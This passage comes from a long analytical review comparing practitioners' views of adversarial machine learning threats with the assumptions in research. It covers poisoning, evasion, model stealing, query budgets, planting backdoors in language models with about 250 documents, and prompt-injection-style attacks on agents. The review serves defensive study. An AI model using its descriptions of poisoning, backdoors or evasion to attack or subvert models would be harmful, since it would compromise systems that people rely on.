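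Grosse and colleagues made up one of the six threats as a control, a pattern in the training data that would supposedly delete the model after training. If respondents had rated anything that sounded dangerous as relevant, this threat should have scored about as high as the others. It averaged 0.26, while every real attack averaged at least 1.71, although some respondents did rate the invented threat as highly relevant. The averages also include respondents who gave no rating. Scores for the invented threat vary so widely that some answers must have been counted as negative numbers, probably those of people who didn't know or didn't understand the description. The low average may therefore reflect confusion as well as good judgement.

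Poisoning had the highest average, at 2.37, followed by evasion at 1.99, backdoors at 1.76, and membership inference and model stealing, both at 1.71. The attacks appeared in the same order in the questionnaire. In their main text, Grosse and colleagues present the ranking as confirming the vote that Kumar and colleagues took, but in an appendix they explain that they could not randomise the order and suspect that respondents got tired. The number of written explanations supports this suspicion, since it fell from 120 for poisoning to 103 for evasion and 85 for model stealing, which came last.

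The survey's open question about security challenges is better evidence, because respondents answered it before they saw descriptions of the attacks. They mentioned poisoning seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once. Kakkad and colleagues got a similar result when they asked the eight people in their survey who had worked with neural networks which attack on such a network was the most plausible. Five chose sending in malicious training data in bulk, two chose altering an input, and one chose reverse engineering. These numbers are very small, but poisoning ranked first in all three studies.

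The next table shows the main reasons that respondents gave Grosse and colleagues. Each number is how many times both coders gave an answer the same label, and one answer could have several labels.

| Attack | Reasons for calling it relevant | Reasons for calling it irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Relevant to our application (10), harms performance (9), affects safety (9) | Attacker has no access to the data (14), not relevant to our use (9), doubts about the attacker (8) |
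| Evasion | Harms performance (11), affects safety (6), leads to wrong decisions (4) | Attacker has no access to the data (11), not relevant to our use (10), doubts about the attacker (7) |
| Membership inference | Data breach (21), leaks business information (3), breaks regulations (3) | Not relevant to our use (10), data not sensitive (9), doubts about the attacker (3), attacker cannot query the model (3) |
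| Model stealing | Loss of intellectual property (8), harm to the business (5), profit for a competitor (5) | Not relevant to our use (13), attacker cannot query the model (7), hard to do (4), doubts about the attacker (3) |

Practitioners did not generally dismiss any of the four attacks. Among those who explained their ratings, 69 found poisoning relevant and 51 did not, while opinion on membership inference was evenly split, 45 to 45.

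People who considered an attack relevant mostly wrote about how it would harm them, while those who dismissed an attack mostly wrote about their own systems. Across the four attacks, they said 42 times that the attack did not apply to their use and 35 times that an attacker would lack access to the data or the model. They doubted the attacker's motives or abilities only 21 times, whereas seven of the 15 participants in the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues had expressed such doubts. Most dismissals in the survey were therefore claims about a particular system that somebody who knew the system could check, but Grosse and colleagues could not check them because the survey was anonymous.

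### How good are the reasons?

Some of the reasons are convincing. One respondent trained models on data from the company's own clinical studies and thought it very unlikely that anyone would interfere with the collection. An outsider would have trouble poisoning such data, but the argument does not cover insiders. Another respondent in the same survey reported that a partner's employees, afraid of automation, had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

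"No access to the data" is a weaker reason for dismissing evasion, since the attacker often supplies the input. A respondent who worked with podcasts explained that several distributors stored the audio, so an attacker would have to corrupt the copies at more than one. This person seems to have imagined someone tampering with finished recordings, but whoever makes a podcast can change the audio before any distributor receives it. Whether a podcaster would want to depends on what the model is for, though there would be an obvious motive if it chose which podcasts to recommend.

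The questionnaire's wording may have caused some of these answers. It described evasion as "altering test data". Researchers use "test data" for any input to a trained model, but many practitioners use it for the examples they set aside to measure accuracy, which normally stay inside the company. The second sentence of the description did mention specially crafted inputs to the trained model, so a careful reader could have worked out the intended meaning.

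Some of the concern about membership inference seems as poorly founded as some of the dismissals. "Data breach" was the most common reason in the whole survey, with 21 mentions, and one respondent feared that the attack would let someone "reverse engineer the inputs". That is closer to model inversion, since in membership inference the attacker already has the record. Membership inference can still do harm, for example by revealing that a person has an illness if everyone in the data has it, but it doesn't give the attacker a database. The questionnaire may have contributed to this misunderstanding too, because it said that the attacker would obtain "crucial information" about the training data.

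Some respondents dismissed membership inference because their training data was public. This is a good argument, because if anyone can download the data, an attacker usually gains little by showing that it contains a given record.

Seven people dismissed model stealing because, they said, outsiders could not query their models. If so, the attack described in the questionnaire would not work against them. Others said they replaced their models so often that a copy would soon be worthless. Frequent replacement may deter a competitor who wants a free product, but a spammer who only needs a copy to test messages can use it until the next update, and perhaps longer if the new model resembles the old one.

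One respondent thought model stealing did not apply because the company would probably run the model on customers' devices, where an attacker would know it anyway. This reasoning is correct for theft through queries. But an attacker may also get white-box access from those devices without stealing anything, so this respondent had more reason than most to think about evasion.

The coders agreed less often about the dismissals of membership inference and model stealing (kappas of 0.53 and 0.55) than about the reasons for taking poisoning seriously (0.79), so the smaller counts in the right-hand column of the table are rough. Nine of the answers that called poisoning relevant, including one that just said "yes", gave no reason.

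### Attack or malfunction?

Security concerns failures that an attacker causes, while safety, as Grosse and colleagues use the term, concerns failures without an attacker, such as a camera misreading a sign in fog. Some respondents treated evasion as a safety problem, including one who thought it might be overfitting.

This view is understandable. An overfitted model does well on its training data and badly on new inputs, and in evasion, a model with good test results also gets a new input wrong. Nobody can tell from the output alone whether someone caused the error on purpose.

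The difference is how often the error happens. Suppose 1,000 spam messages each score 5 on the toy filter, and 1% of them happen to contain two harmless office terms. Those ten messages get through, and the owner may well accept a 1% error rate. But a spammer who knows about the office terms adds two of them to every message, and all 1,000 get through. The filter hasn't changed, but the error rate measured on ordinary spam no longer predicts how much spam will get through.

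The remedies differ for the same reason. More varied training data might cut the accidental errors from ten to five, but it would not help much against the spammer, who needs only one combination that works and can reuse it. Limiting the number of test messages would slow the spammer down but would not reduce the accidental errors. An engineer who thinks of evasion as overfitting will probably choose more varied data and consider the problem solved.

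Treating an attack as another kind of failure can be useful. A machine learning engineer told Kumar and colleagues that no system could be expected to be immune to spoofing, and wanted to know how a spoofed system might fail and what the worst outcome could be. The answers would help limit the damage whether or not someone caused the failure deliberately. But engineers cannot use this approach to estimate how often the failure will occur, because that depends on whether anyone has a reason to cause it.

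Researchers also have trouble distinguishing attacks from accidents. Grosse and colleagues counted two reports of image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles as evasion attacks, although the respondents doubted that anyone had acted intentionally. The questionnaire introduced its descriptions as threats to AI security, but the description of evasion did not mention an attacker, which may have encouraged respondents to think of accidents.

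The confusion is also older than AML. Grosse and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Loch and colleagues, in which managers introducing information systems ranked deliberate attacks below accidental failures. They also cite a 2007 study by Gross and Rosson, in which ordinary computer users did not distinguish attacks from system failures. Gross and Rosson considered this a reasonable simplification for consumers. A consumer with a broken program needs somebody to fix it, whatever the cause, but the cause matters to the people in Grosse and colleagues' survey because they more often have to do the fixing themselves.

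### Rankings with more threats on the list

Attacks on models look less important when people rank them together with other threats. *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which 35 experts rated 32 ways attackers could use AI or exploit a defender's AI. Nineteen worked in industry or government and 16 in academia. All had at least two years' experience in both cybersecurity and AI, and several of those in industry were researchers, so they knew more about these threats than most practitioners.

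The experts rated each capability on four aspects, which Mirsky and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and combined into a threat score:

$$T = H \times \frac{(P + A)/2}{D}$$

Here H is the harm to the organisation, P is the attacker's profit from using AI, A is how easily the attacker can carry out the attack, and D is how easily a defender can defeat it. An attack with H = 0.8, P = 0.8, A = 0.6 and D = 0.5 scores 1.12. If better defences raise D to 0.7, the score drops to 0.8. Mirsky and colleagues consider a score above 1 a significant threat, and 19 of the 32 capabilities reached that threshold.

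Industry practitioners and academics both ranked impersonation first, for example with a cloned voice on the telephone. Practitioners ranked targeted phishing, phishing campaigns and building fake personas second to fourth. These attacks all use AI to deceive people and don't require a weakness in the victim's own models. Evading intrusion detection systems, which can involve fooling a model, came seventh on their list. Academics ranked spoofing biometric checks, such as face recognition, second and stealing AI models tenth, but neither made the industry's top ten. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that academics know about biometric spoofing from recent research on fooling the models involved, whereas few organisations rely on biometrics for defence.

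Data exposure has been the main concern in more recent surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports an online survey of 300 IT and security professionals, conducted in the summer of 2025. Asked for their top concern about AI security, 52% named data exposure, 12% a compromise of the model's integrity and 10% data poisoning. Google, which sells cloud and AI services, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

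The Alliance, an industry association, concludes that organisations overlook threats specific to AI, but the percentages alone do not establish this. "Data exposure" could mean a stolen database, an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot or a model revealing its training data, and only the last of these is an AML threat. Grosse and colleagues had the same difficulty with answers such as "data security". A question about the top concern also misses any threats that respondents rank lower. In a survey for Darktrace's *The Attack Surface*, exposure of sensitive data again came first, with 61%, but 34% chose risks to the model's integrity, such as poisoning and adversarial attacks. Respondents must have been able to choose several options, since the percentages add up to 332%. Darktrace sells security products and has an interest in high numbers, but the two surveys are compatible, because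 many people may worry about attacks on models while few put them first.

Interviews suggest that security staff now think of some of these attacks without being asked about them. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants came from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for signs of attack. All had already used language models, and they were recruited through the researchers' contacts, LinkedIn and referrals. Of five risks the interviewers presented, participants rated over-reliance on the model's output highest, mainly because a trusting analyst might miss a real attack. The list deliberately left out attacks on the models themselves, but many participants brought up prompt injection and data poisoning anyway. Practitioners in *Emerging Challenges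 in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) also singled out these two attacks, though only after structured methods had identified them.

The argument about access came up again in Thurner and colleagues' interviews, where one security engineer considered the risk of such attacks high for language models open to the public and lower for private ones. Another participant, whose job was to attack the organisation's own systems, objected that a model on a company's own server is still a target. The engineer's reasoning holds if attackers have to reach the model directly, but not if a private model reads incoming emails or network logs, because outsiders can write some of that text.

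## Do the assumptions in research papers match how companies deploy models?

Many of the practitioners who dismissed an attack said that outsiders could not reach their data or model. An anonymous survey cannot verify this for any one company, but it can measure how common closed systems are. In a second, larger survey in 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what third parties could see, query or obtain, and compared the answers with the assumptions in attack papers.

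The researchers recruited through personal contacts, Twitter, LinkedIn and Slack communities, and did not pay participants. They did not give the questionnaire to people who only used products such as ChatGPT. Of the respondents, 34% worked in organisations with fewer than 50 employees and 28% in those with more than 1,000, and just over half had models in production. Each described one project of their choice ("for example your favorite"). The researchers put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, but that figure assumes a random sample, and these respondents volunteered.

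Seventy of the 271 respondents left some questions blank. Grosse and colleagues kept them in the total, so most of the percentages below are shares of a sample in which between a fifth and a quarter did not answer the question.

### What outsiders can reach

Two arrangements were far more common than the rest. In 32.8% of the sample, third parties could query the model and see its outputs, and in 25.1% they had no access. In another 7.4% they could send queries but not see the outputs, and in 1.8% they could access everything, including the training data and the model's parameters. A further 25.1% of respondents skipped at least one of the four relevant questions. Among the 203 people who answered all four, 44% allowed queries and outputs and 33% allowed no access.

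The next table shows how often outsiders had the access that each attack requires.

| Attack | What an outsider needs | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The parameters, and a way to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | A way to submit inputs, without the parameters | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | A way to submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | A way to submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
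| Attribute inference (working out sensitive attributes of the training data) | The parameters | 4.8% |
| Poisoning, by direct access | The training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor, by direct access | The training data, and a way to submit inputs | 4.7% |

Most research starts by assuming a white-box attacker, but such an attacker could have attacked the models of only about 11 of the 271 respondents. Researchers start with this attacker to find the worst case, and the low figure does not refute that reason. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) concede in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, that the white-box setting does not always represent practical cases. Because so few respondents' models were open to this attacker, a white-box success rate is a poor measure of how many companies are at risk.

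In 4.1% of the sample, outsiders could have stolen the model through queries, but the attack would have been pointless because they had open access to the model itself.

The survey's figures on third-party access may leave out paying customers with a login, who can steal a model as easily as a stranger can. Grosse and colleagues counted employees and clients as part of the company and anyone else as a "third party". For training data and parameters, the questionnaire also offered the answer "under access control", but the results distinguish only between access and no access, so controlled systems were probably counted as closed. An engineer in Mink and colleagues' study, whose clients could already send adversarial examples, might have truthfully answered in Grosse and colleagues' survey that third parties had no access.

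In other ways, the survey may exaggerate access, because its question about training data did not separate reading from writing. Anyone can download a public data set, but very few people can change the copy a company trains on. The answers also reflect what practitioners believed about their own systems. Someone who thinks an attacker must break into the back end will report an open system as closed.

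An attacker without access to a model's parameters may still know something about them. Almost half the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a model that somebody else had trained, meaning they trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public and an attacker can guess which one it is, the attacker starts with gray-box access.

### How many queries an attacker gets

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that attacks use. They took their evasion papers from *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), which compiled the results of 20 black-box attacks, and their 40 model-stealing papers from a similar survey.

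| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Evasion papers that use this many | Model-stealing papers that use this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No reply | 19.1% | – | – |

Practitioners mostly allowed either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most of the papers fall in between. Eight of the 11 evasion papers used between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 13 respondents reported a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is "too generous" to the attacker.

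Comparing row with row is misleading, however, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the owner allows more. To find out how many systems an attack can reach, one has to add up all the rows that allow enough queries. For 1,000 queries, that is

$$7.4 + 1.1 + 15.6 = 24.1\%$$

of the sample, or about five times the 4.8% in the row where most of the evasion papers are. The same sum gives the reach of cheaper and more expensive attacks.

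| Queries the attack needs | Systems it can reach, whole sample | Systems it can reach, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | Up to 44.4% | Up to 55% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 24.1% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | 21% |

Grosse and colleagues calculate this sum only for attacks with fewer than 100 queries, and get 28.8% to 44.4% of the models in their sample. For larger query budgets, they describe the mismatch using single rows.

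Added up this way, the figures support a weaker version of their conclusion. An attack that needs 100 queries fails against at least 52% of the sample, and no improvement in the algorithm will help against a model that accepts no queries. But most of the systems that accept many queries have high limits, so cutting an attack from 100,000 queries to 1,000 lets it reach only 7.4 percentage points more of the sample, and cutting it further to 100 adds another 4.8. The largest gain comes from needing far fewer than 100 queries, which only seven of the 51 papers had achieved.

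The 36.5% in the row labelled "none" probably includes people who allow a few queries. The printed questionnaire has no "none" option. Its lowest answer is "<10", and Grosse and colleagues elsewhere describe the most common replies as fewer than ten queries. If the row does include people who allow a few, an attack that needs only one or two queries could reach more than 44% of the sample. Grosse and colleagues also write that outsiders could not query 48.1% of models, but do not explain why this differs from the table.

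#### What a query budget measures

The evasion papers and the survey count queries differently. The survey asked how many outputs a third party could query during the entire time the model is available, while Mahmood and Rathbun's figures are mostly averages per attacked image. The Square attack, one of the methods on their list that needs the fewest queries, took an average of 73 per image against ResNet50, a common image recognition network. With some luck, someone who wants to get a single picture past a filter can stay within a limit of 100 queries, but someone with 100 pictures needs about 7,300, which puts the same attack two rows further down the table.

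How much testing an attacker has to do depends on whether they can reuse what they learn. A spammer who has found two harmless office terms does not have to test again. An attacker stealing a model needs to copy the whole model only once, so the lifetime limit in the survey is the right comparison.

The Square attack also needs the model's confidence in each category. When the model returned only the chosen category, the attack that needed the fewest queries, among those Mahmood and Rathbun list for the same network and size of change, took 574 on average. Grosse and colleagues had planned to ask whether companies hide confidence values, but dropped the question after test runs because it was too specific for some kinds of AI system. Their sample therefore cannot show which of the two figures applies more often.

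Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) add, in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, that the query budget in a model-stealing paper is an upper limit researchers set for their own experiments. An attack may have copied the model well enough long before it used up the budget, so the ten papers in the row above 100,000 do not prove that stealing takes that many queries. Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on stealing image classifiers (models that sort pictures into categories) and had to work out most of the threat models from the experiments, because only a small fraction of the papers stated one explicitly. Some of those that did then tested something else.

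Their review also shows that papers can allow an attacker many queries while assuming the attacker knows little. More of the papers on model stealing assume an attacker with no access to the original training data and no knowledge of the model's design than assume a well-informed one. These two choices are probably connected, since an attacker without data like the owner's must learn more from the queries. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that both kinds of paper are useful, because attacks that need little knowledge are the greater danger to a well-protected service and a well-informed attacker is the better test of a defence.

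#### When some queries cost more than others

A limit on the number of queries is only one way to make them expensive. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out that many models exist to catch bad content, so their owners react when the model flags something. An attacker can upload a thousand holiday pictures without consequences, but a few forbidden ones may end in a ban. They write the cost of an attack as

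$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ the number that the model flags, $c_0$ the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the extra cost of a flagged one.

Existing attacks do badly by this measure. RayS, the most economical one they tested, needed a median of 328 queries, and the model flagged 244 of them. If each query costs one cent and each flagged query costs an extra dollar for replacement accounts, the attack costs \$247.28, of which only \$3.28 is for the queries themselves. If accounts are locked after five flagged inputs, as in the earlier example based on Evtimov and colleagues' proposal, the attacker would need 49 accounts. So a respondent who reported unlimited queries may still run a system that is hard to attack.

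Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to take more of their steps on the safe side of the boundary. Their version of RayS cut the flagged queries by more than half but made two to three times as many harmless ones. Some other attacks needed up to 1,400 times as many harmless queries to reduce the flagged ones, which is worthwhile only if a flagged query is roughly a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary one.

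#### Attacks without test queries

An attacker who can send only one input, or who never sees the output, can still try a transfer attack. The attacker trains a stand-in model, finds an input that fools it, and submits that input, hoping it will also fool the real model. Grosse and colleagues recommend more work on such attacks, partly because some respondents accepted inputs but showed no outputs.

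Attacks are harder to transfer between models than they look in many papers, where attacker and victim train on the same data. Alecci, Conti and colleagues noticed this when they tried to test the services of large IT companies and did not know what data to train a stand-in model on. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), they ran an experiment in which the attacker's model could differ from the victim's in the source of its training pictures, its design, and the balance between the two categories of picture. For each of three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they collected one set of pictures through Google and another through Bing.

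In about 13,000 tests, Alecci and colleagues found that every kind of mismatch between the attacker's stand-in model and the target model made attacks less successful. A difference in the balance of classes in the training data could hinder them greatly. The attacker usually cannot know whether there is a mismatch. But simple ways of obscuring a picture were also effective, and these need no stand-in. A company that accepts inputs without showing outputs is therefore better protected against the elaborate attacks in the literature than against crude ones.

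### How much training data an attacker can change

Direct access to training data was rare, at 6.6% of the sample. But companies also collect training data from public sources, where someone may have tampered with it. Of the respondents who called their training data inaccessible, 47.1% used no public data, while at least 42% took some from sources such as the internet. For 17.4% of them, public data made up more than half of the training set.

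These people did not necessarily contradict themselves. They probably meant that nobody could access the finished data set, and they may have been right. But an attacker doesn't need that access if they can change a web page before the company collects it.

Grosse and colleagues compared the share of data that is public with the share that attackers alter in the papers Cinà and colleagues had reviewed and in one paper added later.

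| Share of the training data | Poisoning papers that alter this much | Backdoor papers that alter this much | Practitioners with this much public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10% to 30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% |
| No reply | – | – | 20.7% |

The questionnaire had no option between 15% and 25%, so the figures for the two highest shares are rough upper estimates. Together they can total at most 28.6%, since the other rows account for the rest.

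Grosse and colleagues again emphasise that the middle row is popular in research and rare in practice, but the rows are again cumulative. An attack that alters 10% of the data is still possible when a company takes 60% of its data from the web. They calculate that an attack which needs 5% of the data could apply to 40.6% of their sample.

That figure assumes that the attacker controls everything public, which no attacker does. Suppose the toy spam filter trains on 10,000 messages, of which 2,000 come from public collections, and an attacker has placed or changed 1% of those 2,000. The attacker then controls 20 messages, or 0.2% of the training set. A paper that alters 10% to 30% of the training set would assume control of 1,000 to 3,000. The share of public data is an upper bound on what an attacker can change by this route, and usually a very loose one. The criticism that papers assume attackers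 control too much is therefore stronger for poisoning than the survey's own comparison suggests.

But the bound covers only public sources. A company that trains its spam filter on customers' incoming mail might well answer that none of its data is public, even though anyone who knows a customer's email address can add to that data. The same is true of pictures that users upload and of anything that passes in front of a camera.

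The table also makes the research side of the comparison look more clear-cut than it is. Cinà and colleagues' categories are upper limits ("up to 10%", "up to 30%" and higher), so a paper in the middle category may also have tested smaller amounts. In several of the backdoor papers, the attacker is an outside firm that trains the model for the victim, or someone who tampers with the model before it reaches the victim. Such an attacker can alter as much as seems useful, regardless of how much of the victim's data is public.

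A company can also acquire a backdoor by using a model that someone else trained. Only 24.3% of respondents said they used no such models. For the 48.1% who fine-tuned one, an attacker could have planted the backdoor before the company added its own data. Twelve of the 32 backdoor papers study fine-tuning, so research on this threat is reasonably close to practice.

More recent work questions whether the percentage is the right measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested, while 100 were not. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker could control that small a share through public data. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about \$60 would buy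 control of 0.01% of one large collection of web images. If the poisoning result holds for other kinds of model, the older papers assumed far more access than a poisoner needs, and a company with 2% public data is not much safer than one with 50%.

### What an attacker may do to an input

Access is only one part of a threat model. Well before the survey, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised another part, the set S of allowed changes in the standard formula for evasion. They argued that papers on defences restricted the attacker in ways that no real attacker would accept, which is almost the opposite of being "too generous".

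Gilmer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, found the same rules in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small distance ε. Researchers often justify this limit by saying that people should not notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice, but could not find a compelling example.

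They did find a range of looser restrictions, none of which requires the attacker to start from a given input and stay close to it. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep it watchable but can crop the picture or add a border, which viewers will tolerate. A spammer has to deliver the advertisement but can write the rest of the message from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera.

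The papers' examples did not fit the rules either. A popular one was a stop sign with subtle changes that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Practitioners who name break-ins and stolen passwords as the more pressing danger make a similar argument about the easiest way to do damage.

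#### Errors that need no attack

Gilmer and colleagues also propose a simple check on any threat model, which they call the test set attack. The attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. If a model misjudges 5% of ordinary inputs, the probability of at least one error in 20 attempts is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Many defences against small changes to inputs make the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary ones. If a defence raises the error rate to 8%, the probability rises to about 81%, so the defended model is easier to attack in this way.

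Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the best defence then available for handwritten digits, developed by Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attempts to break it with small changes. They drew a line across the digit in a random direction, which was obvious but left the digit legible. They needed a median of six queries to make the model err. That is within the query limits set by up to 44% of Grosse and colleagues' sample, although digits are an easy target and most companies do not classify them.

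Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this in a separate subsection. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easy they are to find and repeat, and whether the same input fools many models. A rare error that an attacker can produce at will, as with the two harmless office terms, may be worse than a common one that occurs at random.

Goodfellow also suggested a way to decide whether a defence is worth its price, which depends on how often an attacker is present. Suppose a defence costs 3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 27 points on attacked ones. If a share p of the inputs comes from attackers, the defence pays when

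$$27p > 3(1 - p),$$

that is, when p is above 10%. In a real comparison that Goodfellow cites, the threshold for one defence was 7.1%. A practitioner who expects almost no attacks of this kind would be right to leave such a defence out, and one who runs a spam filter might be right to include it, even if both accept the same research results.

A year later, Carlini and colleagues defended small, bounded changes as a useful exercise. Gilmer and colleagues accept such work when its purpose is to understand how models behave, but they object to calling it security. If a paper does make that claim, they ask for an example of at least one real system in which the attacker would face the assumed restrictions.

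#### Pictures and tables

Most of the papers in this debate attack image models, but many companies use models that take other kinds of input. Of the 47 model-stealing papers that Oliynyk and colleagues examined, 38 used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and an attacker can change any of them slightly. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 53% of the respondents had models that take between 10 and 1,000 numbers as input, often with many training examples. The researchers know of no thorough research on the security of models with few inputs and many training examples.

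Allowing every number to change by up to ε makes little sense for such data. Someone who applies for a loan can wait a month or close a credit card, but cannot lower their age. A small change to their reported income may be easy or impossible, depending on who checks it. Among the respondents, 37.8% worked with an expert in the subject their data came from, and researchers would probably need one too to say which changes are realistic.

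### Tighter assumptions in newer research

Some newer research on evasion explicitly aims for attacks that need few queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) describes an attack on image models that return only the predicted category. The attack starts from an image in the category the attacker wants and moves it step by step towards the image the attacker wants to submit, while keeping the model's answer the same. Covering 60% of that distance took 251 queries on average, compared with 845 for the next best method. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for the same restricted output that chooses its starting direction without queries, and includes commercial services in its tests.

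Using fewer queries makes an attack cheaper and harder to notice. But it opens up few additional targets, at least by the survey's figures, because 251 and 845 queries are both between 100 and 1,000, and only 4.8% of the sample had a limit in that range.

The change is more obvious in research on agents, language models that can use tools such as web search or a file system. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counted 77 papers on threats to agents that stated what access the attacker had. Of these, 51.9% assumed black-box access, 27.3% assumed no access to the model, and only 15.6% assumed white-box access. The usual attacker in this literature is an outsider without special privileges who places text where the agent will read it. But researchers may not be assuming weaker attackers in general. The same survey observes that the assumed access depends on which part of the system is attacked,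 and papers on backdoors in agents still tend to assume the attacker can interfere with training.

Two recent papers describe the attacker's limits in unusual detail. In *JevBreak* (2026), the target is a model that answers a set question about a record, such as a complaint or a contract. The attacker can add text to one field of the record, sees only the answer and its probabilities, and pays for each query. The attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular answer chosen in advance, which is harder than causing just any error. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one language model to attack others and lets it change a single tool result, such as one search hit, or a few unimportant files. The attacking model gets a limited number of queries, but it usually knows the user's latest message, and after a query it sometimes gets a record of everything the target model did. An outsider who plants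 text on a web page would rarely see the message or the record.

*FRAME* (2025) is a method for assessing AML risks in which the people responsible for a system rate how easily an attacker could obtain the training data, interfere with the labels or manipulate the running model's inputs. The method therefore does not fix the attacker's access in advance. Some practitioners had confused access to the data with control over the inputs when they dismissed evasion, and the separate ratings distinguish the two.

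## How are deployed models attacked, and does that justify low concern?

Survey figures on access show what outsiders could do to companies' models, but not whether anyone has attacked them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looks for real attacks. The team came from two universities and companies including Meta and Norton. The gradient in the title is the direction in which a model's loss rises fastest, and the standard white-box attack on a neural network follows it in small steps.

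The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Of the more than 1,600 reports it held in August 2022, two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". The researchers then asked a cybersecurity company whether its analysts ever came across adversarial examples, and searched the company's logs for them.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

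The company sells a detector for phishing pages, which imitate a real firm's website to collect passwords. Several image models examine a screenshot of each page, for instance to recognise the logo or find a login form, and together produce a score. The system blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends those with unclear scores to human analysts. It examined hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues limited their search to the 40 domains that phishers imitated most, and started from 9,174 pages that the system had sent to analysts.

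Two of the researchers searched these screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after viewing about 4,600 screenshots. The rest had confused the detector only because they looked unlike its training data, for example when a firm had a new logo. The 100 candidates used the following tricks.

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
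| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Blurring, cropping or stretching a logo makes it harder for software to read the company's name. Phishers have done this for decades, and it requires no knowledge of the model. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers prefer low-effort methods that work, but concede they cannot be certain how anyone made a particular page. When they presented the paper in 2023, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" on a closing slide in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

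The sample also contains only pages with an unclear score. An attacker who followed the standard formula for evasion would push the score as far towards "harmless" as possible, and a page with a clearly harmless score never reaches an analyst. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and give a deployed detector trouble, but weaker evidence that nobody uses mathematical attacks.

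Attackers do get past all of a company's defenses by other means. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues) studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. Many relied on cloaking, in which a website hides its real content from automated scanners.

### The layers around a model

Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence on Facebook. The first looks for automation and stops scripts, including any that would send a model thousands of test queries. The second checks whether the account, or whatever else gives permission to post, is genuine. The third looks at behaviour, such as how fast an account acts. Only the fourth examines the post's content, partly with the kind of deep learning models that research papers usually attack.

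Suppose each of four layers independently stops 80% of spam posts (an invented figure). Then $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, of the posts get through. If a spammer learns to fool the content models every time, this rises to $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, and the other three layers still stop 992 out of 1,000 posts.

The spammer also learns little from failing. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human or do nothing for a while, and the same post can get different responses at different times. Few people who see an advertisement for fake sunglasses buy them, so a spammer has to post a lot to earn anything, and the third layer detects the heavy posting. A spammer who posts rarely and imitates an ordinary user is harder to catch, but Apruzzese and colleagues consider it acceptable to miss such spammers because their approach takes a lot of effort for little return.

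#### Queries are cheap and people are expensive

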